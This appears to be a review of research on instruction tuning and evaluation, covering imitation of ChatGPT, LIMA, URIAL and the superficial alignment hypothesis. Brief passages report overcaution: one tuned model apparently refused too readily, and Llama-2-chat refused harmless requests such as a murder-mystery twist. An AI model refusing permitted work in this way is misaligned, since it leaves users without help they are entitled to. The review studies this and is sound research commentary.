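The results changed when Gudibande and colleagues trained models for one task at a time. For Natural Questions, they gave ChatGPT a few sample questions and answers and had it write 6,000 more like them. For summarisation, they had it summarise 200,000 passages from an existing dataset, then tested the models on news articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary.

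| Test and base model | No tuning | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |
| News summaries, 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| News summaries, 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

Targeted training closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT on Natural Questions. The 6,000 training examples probably taught the model to recognise this kind of question and give the short answer that the scoring program accepts, rather than teaching it the answers to the test questions. If so, LLaMA-13B already had more factual knowledge than its score of 20 suggested, and part of the gap came from the format of its answers.

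The same reasoning applies to the fall from 20 to 15. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model trained on chatty answers may add words that make a correct answer count as wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They prompted the models for one or two words and gave three examples, which should have limited the problem but may not have removed it.

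They also raised a more worrying possibility. If a small model learns to repeat facts that it has no basis for knowing, it may learn to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with a base model from Google, PaLM 2-S. They asked it thousands of factual questions many times over and called a fact "unknown" if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on new questions. Their results fit a simple formula:

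$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, as a share of the training set, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. Learning known facts made the model better at answering new questions, and learning unknown ones made it worse by about as much.

The model learned unknown facts slowly, so its accuracy fell late in training. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, accuracy was 37.5%. After 50 passes it was 25.8%. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later research in which models also became more likely to produce newly learned names in unrelated contexts.

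Gudibande and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, so facts new to the model probably explain little of the drop on Natural Questions. Such facts are more likely to cause a drop when developers train for many passes on a stronger model's answers.

### The same tuned models under GPT-4, experts and benchmarks

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) used more kinds of training data and more judges. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, fine-tuned LLaMA on 12 public datasets, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers with those of Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, on 805 prompts. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA-13B.

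| Training data | Average answer length in the data (tokens) | GPT-4 win rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3% | 14.5% |
| FLAN V2 (existing language tasks) | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6% | 20.0% |
| Worked reasoning steps | 53 | 6.0% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| Alpaca (answers by Davinci-003) | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| Alpaca prompts, answers by GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9% | 16.5% |
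| OpenAssistant | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3% | 27.0% |
| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | – | 83.6% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

The model trained on FLAN V2 had the best MMLU score of all the tuned 13B models and the lowest GPT-4 win rate. The one trained on worked reasoning steps had the best mathematics score in the table but only a slightly higher win rate. Both had learned from very short answers. The two Alpaca models were trained on the same prompts, and replacing Davinci-003's answers with longer ones from GPT-4 nearly tripled the win rate but raised MMLU by only 1.9 points. Length is not the only possible cause, because the new answers were also better and the judge may have preferred a style close to its own.

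Across the 13B models, GPT-4's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues built a dummy judge that chose whichever answer had more distinct tokens. Its win rates were generally too high, but they accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates. Counting distinct tokens was therefore enough to predict most of GPT-4's ranking without checking whether the answers were true. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was counting words, since a model that knows more may also have more to write.

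For the human evaluation, Wang and colleagues recruited 18 researchers and students and encouraged them to look things up. The raters judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it met the request without significant errors, and separately judged which of two answers was more helpful. Pairs of raters agreed 84% of the time on acceptability and 72% on helpfulness, with partial credit for ties.

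The experts agreed with the other judges on the large differences. They rated a 65-billion-parameter model above a 7-billion one with the same tuning, and ChatGPT above both. But the judges gave different results for one pair of models: Tülu-7B, which Wang and colleagues had trained on a mixture of human and GPT answers, and LLaMA-65B, trained only on the human part. GPT-4 gave Tülu-7B a higher win rate (48.6% versus 43.4%), but LLaMA-65B scored higher on MMLU (60.4% versus 44.8%) and GSM8K (60% versus 25%). The experts also found more of LLaMA-65B's answers acceptable. They did not compare the two models directly, so they might still have found Tülu-7B's fuller answers more helpful.

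### Does imitation really add nothing?

Unlike Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley, Wang and colleagues expected imitation data to bring large improvements if it covered a wide range of skills, because their scores varied so much between datasets. In the table, training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU score by 7 points and nearly doubled its GSM8K score. Gudibande and colleagues had used much the same kind of data and found no gain on either test.

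Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups ran the tests. The 7-point gain on MMLU was measured on questions asked without examples. When Wang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, as the Berkeley group did, untuned LLaMA-13B rose to 46.4% and the gain from tuning shrank to 1.3 points. So most of the gain came from learning how to respond to the test. On HumanEval, with one attempt per problem, the score was 16.2% before tuning and 16.1% after.

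The GSM8K result is harder to explain. The gain was 25 of the 200 problems that Wang and colleagues sampled, and it depended on the model writing out its reasoning. LLaMA-7B showed no gain. The training settings may also have mattered. The Berkeley group reported a learning rate of 0.002, 100 times what Wang and colleagues used for models of this size, and a rate that high can damage what a base model already does well.

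Wang and colleagues also found a gain on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions. LLaMA-13B gave true and informative answers to about a quarter of the questions before training on ShareGPT and to 60% afterward, compared with 75% for ChatGPT. A small model seems able to copy ChatGPT's habit of caution about popular myths, even if it can't copy the knowledge behind ChatGPT's other answers. On prompts designed to produce hate speech, the same training cut LLaMA-13B's toxic responses from 82.6% to 2.5%. That is well below ChatGPT's 27.7%, probably because the model had learned to refuse too readily.

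*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), a follow-up with a newer data mixture, reports larger gains. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-13B from 25% to 46% on GSM8K but only from 52.0% to 55.4% on MMLU. This fits the idea that SFT can teach a model to work through problems more easily than it can add facts.

Gudibande and colleagues listed several limits of their study. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate its lead. They tried only simple ways of collecting data and trained only with SFT, though ChatGPT could also supply feedback for RLHF. The first version of their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), called imitation a false promise. The published version added GSM8K and summarisation and softened the conclusion to say that imitation can teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output but falls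 short in many other ways.

### Orca and later attempts

In June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft published the most direct reply, *Orca*, which argued that earlier imitation models had learned from data that was too limited and too shallow. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, which were both instructed to explain their reasoning step by step. They tested Orca mainly on benchmarks with answer keys, so style alone could not earn it a good score.

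On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, slightly more than ChatGPT's 48.9% and over twice Vicuna's 23.3%. On AGIEval, which draws on exams such as university and law school entrance tests, Orca scored 41.7%, compared with 47.2% for ChatGPT and 29.3% for Vicuna. Orca's improvement over Vicuna was much smaller when GPT-4 rated their responses, at about 10 percentage points on a scale where ChatGPT's quality is 100%.

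Orca shows that imitation can improve scores on reasoning tests, but it does not cleanly refute the Berkeley study. Gudibande and colleagues had written that matching ChatGPT broadly might take an enormous and much more varied dataset, and Orca's was dozens of times larger than theirs. Orca's prompts also came from the FLAN collection of language tasks, which look more like benchmark questions than like chat, so in that respect it resembles targeted imitation on a very large scale.

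The comparison with Vicuna may also exaggerate the benefit of explanations. When Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on Big-Bench Hard without written reasoning, it scored 37.1% untuned and 23.1% after training on ShareGPT. Their prompts included three solved examples and the Orca team's included none, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, Vicuna may have scored low partly because, as a chat model, it no longer answers in the expected form.

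Later work has confirmed that the content of the imitation data matters. In Wang and colleagues' table, human-written reasoning steps raised the GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%, and since 2025 developers have widely used reasoning traces from larger models to train smaller ones. But copying a stronger model can make a competent one worse. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) fine-tuned coding models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on material from Claude, Codex or Grok. On basic Python problems, the 7B model's score fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, and the 32B model's from 82.0% to between 77.3% and 80.0%.

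On harder competition problems, training on all three teachers' material lowered the student's score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check raised it from 5.9% to 7.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 68 problems, which would mean the gain was a single problem. The harm from imitation on the basic problems is therefore the more reliable result.

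None of these comparisons with ChatGPT can isolate the effect of RLHF, because ChatGPT also had a stronger base model. Gudibande and colleagues thought that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily copy the persona of the other's model without paying for the other's training data. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on several public datasets and compared the results with Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had made from the same base model with SFT and RLHF. Meta's version did better than all of theirs. They attribute its lead either to RLHF or to a larger and better set of SFT examples, and their experiment can't separate the two.

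## LIMA: 1,000 training examples compared with RLHF models

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried light tuning without copying ChatGPT's answers. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, mostly from web forums, and used no preference optimisation. They reported that people found the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Bard's on 58%, and those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%.

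LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment". Zhou and colleagues trained the model to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model has picked up many ways of writing from its pretraining text, and tuning gets it to use the one that suits an assistant. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

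### The 1,000 examples

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, short fiction and poems | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves and lightly edited another 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The paper's introduction describes all 250 as written by hand. In their own answers, the researchers kept a uniform tone and often began by acknowledging the question.

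LIMA took the top-voted answer to each question from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, if the answer's score was at least 10. It excluded answers that were written in the first person, shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. Votes express human preferences, so preferences helped to choose LIMA's training data, as they had for Guanaco, although the model never trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The selection also favoured long answers. Answers in the whole training set average about 685 tokens, roughly ten times as many as in the Alpaca data.

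Zhou and colleagues also relied on human judgment to choose the final version of the model, which they picked by hand using 50 prompts they had set aside. They did this because perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, got worse during training while the answers seemed to get better.

### Wins, ties and losses

The test had 300 prompts. Seventy came from Reddit, and one group of the researchers wrote the other 230. A different group wrote the training prompts, but the paper reports that the two groups had been in significant contact beforehand, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than an outsider's would.

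Each model generated one answer per prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs with the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with Anthropic's Claude and Alpaca-65B, as well as Bard, GPT-4 and Davinci-003. Claude's reinforcement learning used feedback from an AI model. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca-65B by fine-tuning LLaMA-65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

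In the table, LIMA's lead is its wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

| Opponent | Crowd workers: win / tie / loss (%) | Lead | GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | −39 ± 9 | 19 / 15 / 66 | −47 ± 9 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | −30 ± 9 | 14 / 23 / 63 | −49 ± 8 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | −9 ± 10 | 27 / 26 / 47 | −20 ± 9 |
| Davinci-003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | +9 ± 10 | 54 / 23 / 23 | +31 ± 9 |
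| Alpaca-65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | +27 ± 10 | 64 / 19 / 17 | +47 ± 9 |

The paper gives no margins of error. The ones here are 95% margins for 300 prompts, where *w* and *l* are the shares of wins and losses:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{300}}$$

They account only for chance variation in which prompts were in the test, not for the fact that the researchers wrote most of the prompts.

All three headline percentages are win-or-tie rates, each with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The 43% against GPT-4 combines 18% wins and 25% ties, and by the same measure GPT-4 scored 82% against LIMA. The news site The Decoder nevertheless headlined its story *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*. LIMA lost to Bard more often than it won, despite its 58% win-or-tie rate.

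Crowd workers preferred LIMA on 132 prompts and Davinci-003 on 105, a less decisive result than the 65% figure suggests. If the two models were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

Whether LIMA matched these RLHF models therefore depends on the judge. LIMA was roughly level with Bard and Davinci-003 in the crowd workers' judgments, since neither gap is larger than its margin of error. It was clearly worse than Bard and clearly better than Davinci-003 in GPT-4's judgments.

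The gaps are wider in every row when GPT-4 is the judge, plausibly because crowd workers are less consistent, and careless or random verdicts pull any result towards an even split. A preference by GPT-4 for its own answers doesn't explain the pattern, because changing the judge made the least difference, 8 points, in the row where GPT-4 was judging its own answers.

### How often the judges agreed

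Zhou and colleagues argued that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They measured this with tie-discounted accuracy, which gives two judges one point when their verdicts match, half a point when exactly one of them calls a tie, and nothing when they pick opposite winners. Suppose two judges compare ten pairs of answers. They give the same verdict on six, one of them calls a tie on three, and they pick opposite winners on the last. Their score is

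$$\frac{6\times 1+3\times 0.5+1\times 0}{10}=75\%$$

although they gave the same verdict only 60% of the time.

On 50 shared comparisons, the agreement score was 82% between two crowd workers, 78% between a crowd worker and GPT-4, 79% between a researcher and GPT-4, and 78% between two researchers. These scores look high partly because two judges get half a point when only one of them calls a tie. The crowd workers called about 23% of all pairs ties, so a judge who called every pair a tie would score about 61% against them. Zhou and colleagues had also selected the crowd workers with the highest agreement.

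With only 50 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 percentage points. The difference between 82% and 78% is two points out of 50, which is too small to show that GPT-4 agrees with people less than they agree with each other. The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference of several percentage points.

Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Two judges who always picked the longer answer, for example, would agree every time, whatever the answers said. *AlpacaFarm* found that both its crowd workers and its LLM judges did prefer longer answers. The LIMA study had no independent standard, such as an expert checking the facts in each answer, to show whether its judges were right.

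### What the researchers graded themselves

Zhou and colleagues graded a random sample of 50 of LIMA's answers. They rated 25 excellent, 19 passing and 6 failing, so 88% met the requirements of the prompt. They didn't grade any other model this way, so there is no comparable figure for the 88%. They found a training example in a related format for 43 of the 50 prompts. LIMA failed 4 of 20 prompts of unfamiliar kinds, but 20 prompts are too few to tell whether it does worse on them.

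The 300 prompts each required only a single reply. When the researchers held ten longer conversations with LIMA, it stopped following the instructions within three exchanges in six of them. They then added 30 example dialogues to the training set and retrained the model. By the researchers' own grading, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so this is some of the better evidence in the paper that the model already had the ability.

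LIMA was also tested for safety on a smaller set of 30 sensitive prompts. Its training data included 13 examples in which the assistant fully or partly refuses a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 test prompts (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused some plainly harmful requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was only implied. When one user hinted at drugging a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA named a drug that would work.

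Six out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues published no safety figures for the opponents on the same prompts, so the check can't show whether LIMA was less safe than an RLHF model. This omission is serious because developers use RLHF to make models safer as well as more helpful. The overall win rate doesn't show this either, because only a tenth of the prompts were sensitive.

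By the paper's own account, LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer. The main comparison used only one answer per prompt, so it couldn't measure how often that happens.

### From a small training set to the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues wrote that their results strongly supported the hypothesis. As part of their case, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on between 2,000 and 32,000 Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT rate the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The ratings hardly changed as the number of examples grew, but better and more varied data raised them. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples earned a rating of 3.83, compared with 3.33 for unfiltered ones and 3.49 for wikiHow articles, which are less varied because they all answer "how to" questions.

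However, ChatGPT's instructions described a top-scoring answer as one that uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A judge using that scale partly measures format, which is what tuning teaches according to the hypothesis, and could easily miss a change in knowledge. GPT-4's scores barely reflected such a change when Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on more data. The comparison of filtered and unfiltered data is also partly confounded by answer length, because the filter removed short answers.

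The hypothesis is about knowledge and capabilities, so a benchmark with known correct answers would have been the natural test. The LIMA paper reports no such results for LIMA or the models it was compared with. Other researchers later used mathematics problems to score models trained on LIMA's data, and compared them with models trained on much larger SFT sets.

Some early follow-up work was favourable to LIMA. In *LIMIT*, Jha and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on sets of 1,000 to 60,000 examples and found that 1,000 to 6,000 were enough for good results both on standard benchmarks and with an LLM judge. For the LLM judge, they reused LIMA's 300 prompts but drew three answers to each, which reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky sample. The study compared only amounts of SFT data, so its results don't show how these models compare with RLHF models.

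Even if a small training set is enough, as the hypothesis predicts, that doesn't prove the hypothesis. A small set could be enough for everyday chat even if the hypothesis were false for mathematics or programming. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that such studies show superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, but don't fully validate the hypothesis.

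One problem is that the hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definitions. Supporters have therefore counted different things as evidence, such as tuning with few examples, changing few of the model's parameters, or using only a prompt. The vagueness has also let critics choose readings that are easy to attack. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it.

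*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes replacing the debate over SFT and reinforcement learning with the question of whether training makes behaviour the model could already produce more likely, or adds behaviour that was out of its reach. Either method can do either. Very good demonstrations may teach a model something new, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could do before. Applying this distinction to LIMA would require knowing what untuned LLaMA-65B could produce with a good prompt or many attempts, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

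### The same base model with and without RLHF

LIMA's clearest success was against Alpaca-65B, which was also built on LLaMA-65B. Human judges and GPT-4 both preferred LIMA by a wide margin, although Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples and about six times as much text (4.4 million tokens, by Zheng and colleagues' count, against LIMA's 750,000). Length may explain part of the win. In *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning*, models tuned on LIMA's data wrote answers averaging 212 tokens, while those tuned on Alpaca's averaged 86. The result is still good evidence that people and GPT-4 can prefer a model tuned on 1,000 well-chosen examples to one tuned on 52,000 mediocre ones. But neither model had any preference optimisation, so the comparison is not evidence about the value of RLHF.

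The opponents trained with preference optimisation all came from other companies and used other base models. LIMA's lead over Davinci-003 could therefore come from LLaMA's pretraining as easily as from the quality of the 1,000 examples. Davinci-003 was also a fairly weak opponent by then. Two months earlier, five students had compared it blind with their own Alpaca-7B, a model about a ninth the size of LIMA. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) reports that Alpaca won 90 comparisons and Davinci-003 won 89.

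In the same month LIMA came out, *AlpacaFarm* tested LLaMA-7B with and without RLHF. Crowd workers compared each version's answers with Davinci-003's on 805 prompts.

| Version of LLaMA-7B | Win rate against Davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, then RLHF | 55.1% |

These results partly support the case for LIMA. SFT accounts for 38 of the 49 points gained, and five times as much SFT data did not help. But RLHF added almost 11 points, which counts against the rest of the case. *AlpacaFarm* also reports a gain of about 10 points, as scored by LLM judges, from RLHF trained on simulated feedback.

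Some of that gain may be length bias. RLHF more than doubled the average answer length, from 278 characters to 637 (the paper says 637 tokens, but answers were capped at 300 tokens). The crowd workers even gave the 7-billion-parameter model a slightly higher win rate than ChatGPT, which was told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. The researchers attributed this to the judges' preference for longer answers.

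Meta itself followed LIMA in favoring a limited set of clean examples, but it kept RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its next family of models, cites the LIMA paper for the finding that such a set can be enough. The developers left out millions of examples from outside datasets, stopped after collecting 27,540 of their own, and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those its human annotators wrote. They therefore moved effort from writing answers to comparing them, and collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for RLHF.

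Human raters compared the final 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. The Llama 2 model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. With GPT-4 as the judge, on a separate set of prompts, its win rate was above 60%. *Llama 2* acknowledges that the prompts for the human raters included no coding or reasoning. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the underlying base model scored 29.9%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

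## URIAL: an untuned model with a three-example prompt

LIMA's developers cut the training set to 1,000 examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, introduced a method that requires no training. The method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment), puts instructions and three example answers in front of each question and lets a base model continue the text. GPT-4 rated Llama-2-70B with this prompt slightly above the version that Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. In 2024, on a different set of questions, GPT-4 rated the RLHF version slightly higher, and it rated newer tuned models far above their prompted base models.

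### Comparing two models token by token

The idea came from a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its RLHF version, Llama-2-7B-chat. Lin and colleagues had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's answer up to that point, then checked how the base model ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

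The remaining tokens, which Lin and colleagues call shifted, were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were usually the base model's most probable tokens too. Shifts were most common at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues took this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But shifted tokens were about as rare in two models tuned only with SFT, so the comparison does not isolate what RLHF adds.

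A small share of changed tokens can still change an answer a great deal. The test put the base model back on the chat model's track at every step: a "sorry" or "Here are some" was already in the text when the base model predicted what came next. Writing alone, it would choose its own opening and continue from there. If it agreed with the chat model at 77.7% of positions, independently of one another, it would write the same first ten tokens only

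$$0.777^{10}\approx 8\%$$

of the time. Different words can carry the same content, of course, but some single tokens decide the whole answer. One that begins with "I cannot" is usually a refusal.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much a few tokens can affect a model's accuracy. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained version solved about 25% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the base model about 8%. When the team had the base model generate about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's answers (roughly 29 per answer, at points where the two models differed most), accuracy fell to about 8%. Having the trained model generate under 4% of the tokens in the base model's answers raised accuracy to 25%.

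This training was not RLHF. The result partly supports the hypothesis, because the trained model's preferred token was nearly always among the base model's top three. The base model could have written the better answer but rarely did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts the token evidence for style but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) found something similar for open-ended questions. Given example answers and hints about the content, a base model wrote answers that were as similar to the chat model's answers as those were to each other. Without such help, the base model often spread the useful information in one chat answer over several attempts.

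### The prompt and its first scores

URIAL's prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question. It begins with a system prompt, which contains general instructions to give helpful, honest and safe answers. Three example questions with answers follow. The questions are how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can legally get a confession, and what some types of renewable energy are. The answers are "restyled" to resemble ChatGPT's, with a friendly opening, usually a numbered list, and a polite closing. The answer to the torture question is a refusal with some advice.

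Restyling raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 3.18 out of 5 with plain examples to 4.33 with URIAL. Its answers also grew from 87 words to 200, so length bias may account for some of the gain.

The test set had 1,000 prompts from existing collections. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on five qualities and gave a short reason for each score. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to the other 200, which were harmful requests. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five quality scores and the safety score.

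| | Llama-2-70B, URIAL | Llama-2-70B-chat (RLHF) | Mistral-7B, URIAL | Mistral-7B-Instruct (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.72 | 4.50 | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Clarity | 4.95 | 4.92 | 4.89 | 4.87 |
| Factuality | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Depth | 4.30 | 4.28 | 4.18 | 3.89 |
| Engagement | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.74 | 4.47 |
| Safety | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Average | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
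| Words per answer | 171 | 258 | 186 | 155 |

Length bias does not explain the 70B result, because the prompted model's answers were a third shorter than the chat model's. It could have helped the prompted Mistral, whose answers were longer than those of the model it was compared with. The prompted Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version, almost entirely because of a lower safety score.

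The scores are bunched near the top of the scale. GPT-4 averaged only 4.8, so this form of scoring could barely separate a prompted Llama 2 from the best model of the time. The 70B model's lead of 0.07 comes mostly from helpfulness. Lin and colleagues explain that the chat model sometimes refused harmless requests, such as one for a twist in a murder mystery. They ran it with Meta's recommended system prompt, which stresses safety and may have led to more refusals. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* that the same system prompt lowered the chat model's score from 6.31 to 5.91 on MT-Bench, the two-turn test from the Vicuna team's later study.

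URIAL's system prompt asks for answers that are "well-structured", detailed and engaging, which is close to the wording of the judge's scoring form. This overlap probably gave URIAL little unfair advantage. When Huang and colleagues removed the system prompt from the 70B model's input, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model's average score fell only from 4.83 to 4.79. Removing the examples instead cut it to 3.81.

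GPT-4 rated factuality without reference answers, so the score reflects only whether a claim looked right to GPT-4. On Natural Questions, which has an answer key, Huang and colleagues also found that the prompted 70B model beat the chat model, 34.3% to 29.4%. The untuned model with no added prompt did best, at 42.2%. However, the scoring program checked only the first sentence for the answer, so it could mark a correct reply wrong if the reply began with a polite opening. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, the chat model scored 45.5% and the prompted model 31.1%. The base model scored 30.9% without URIAL, so the prompt hardly helped.

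Human raters also compared the two 70B models on 100 prompts. They preferred the prompted model in 16.5% and the chat model in 8.4%, and called the other 75.1% ties. With so few prompts, the 8-point lead has a margin of error of about 10 points. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) later published pairwise results for each quality on its project page. The prompted 70B model still led on helpfulness, but on factuality it won 9.4% of comparisons, lost 9.4% and tied the rest.

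### The second scoring, on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares prompted and tuned models on MT-Bench. Most of the prompted models' scores come from AI2's page. GPT-4 gave each answer one overall score out of 10. Each cell in the table shows the prompted base model's score first and the tuned model's second.

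| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

In the first two rows, which are models from the original study, the tuned versions lead by less than 0.2 points. In the other three rows, they lead by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

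### Why the verdicts differ

For the two original pairs, the prompted models are ahead on the first turn, as they were in Lin and colleagues' test, where every prompt needed a single reply. They fall behind overall because of the second turn. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so the prompt doesn't show how to handle a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the tuned model scored 7.73. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained only 0.13.

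The first-turn lead is also fragile. When Huang and colleagues used a different version of URIAL's prompt, Llama-2-70B scored 6.34 on the first turn, below the 6.65 scored by its chat model.

The larger gaps are mostly due to stronger tuned models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted 70B model's first-turn score rose by only 0.10, while the tuned model's rose by 1.59. The tuned models that URIAL had matched were fairly easy to match. Zhao and colleagues add that the best examples may vary between base models, and that Lin and colleagues chose theirs without using the newer base models.

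On MT-Bench, GPT-4's base model with the three-example prompt came closest to the tuned GPT-4 in mathematics (5.98 against 6.80) and fell furthest behind in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95). This is unexpected, because a prompt that mainly teaches style should help least in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are three of the benchmark's eight categories. Each category has only ten questions, but the pattern suggests that the base model had much of the ability and that three examples did not make it a reliable conversational partner.

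The scoring form affects how large a difference looks. The gap between the prompted Llama-2-70B and GPT-4 was 0.05 points on Lin and colleagues' form, about 1% of the range from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench it was 1.88 points, or 21% of the range from 1 to 10. Safety made up a sixth of the average on Lin and colleagues' form, while MT-Bench has no separate score for it.

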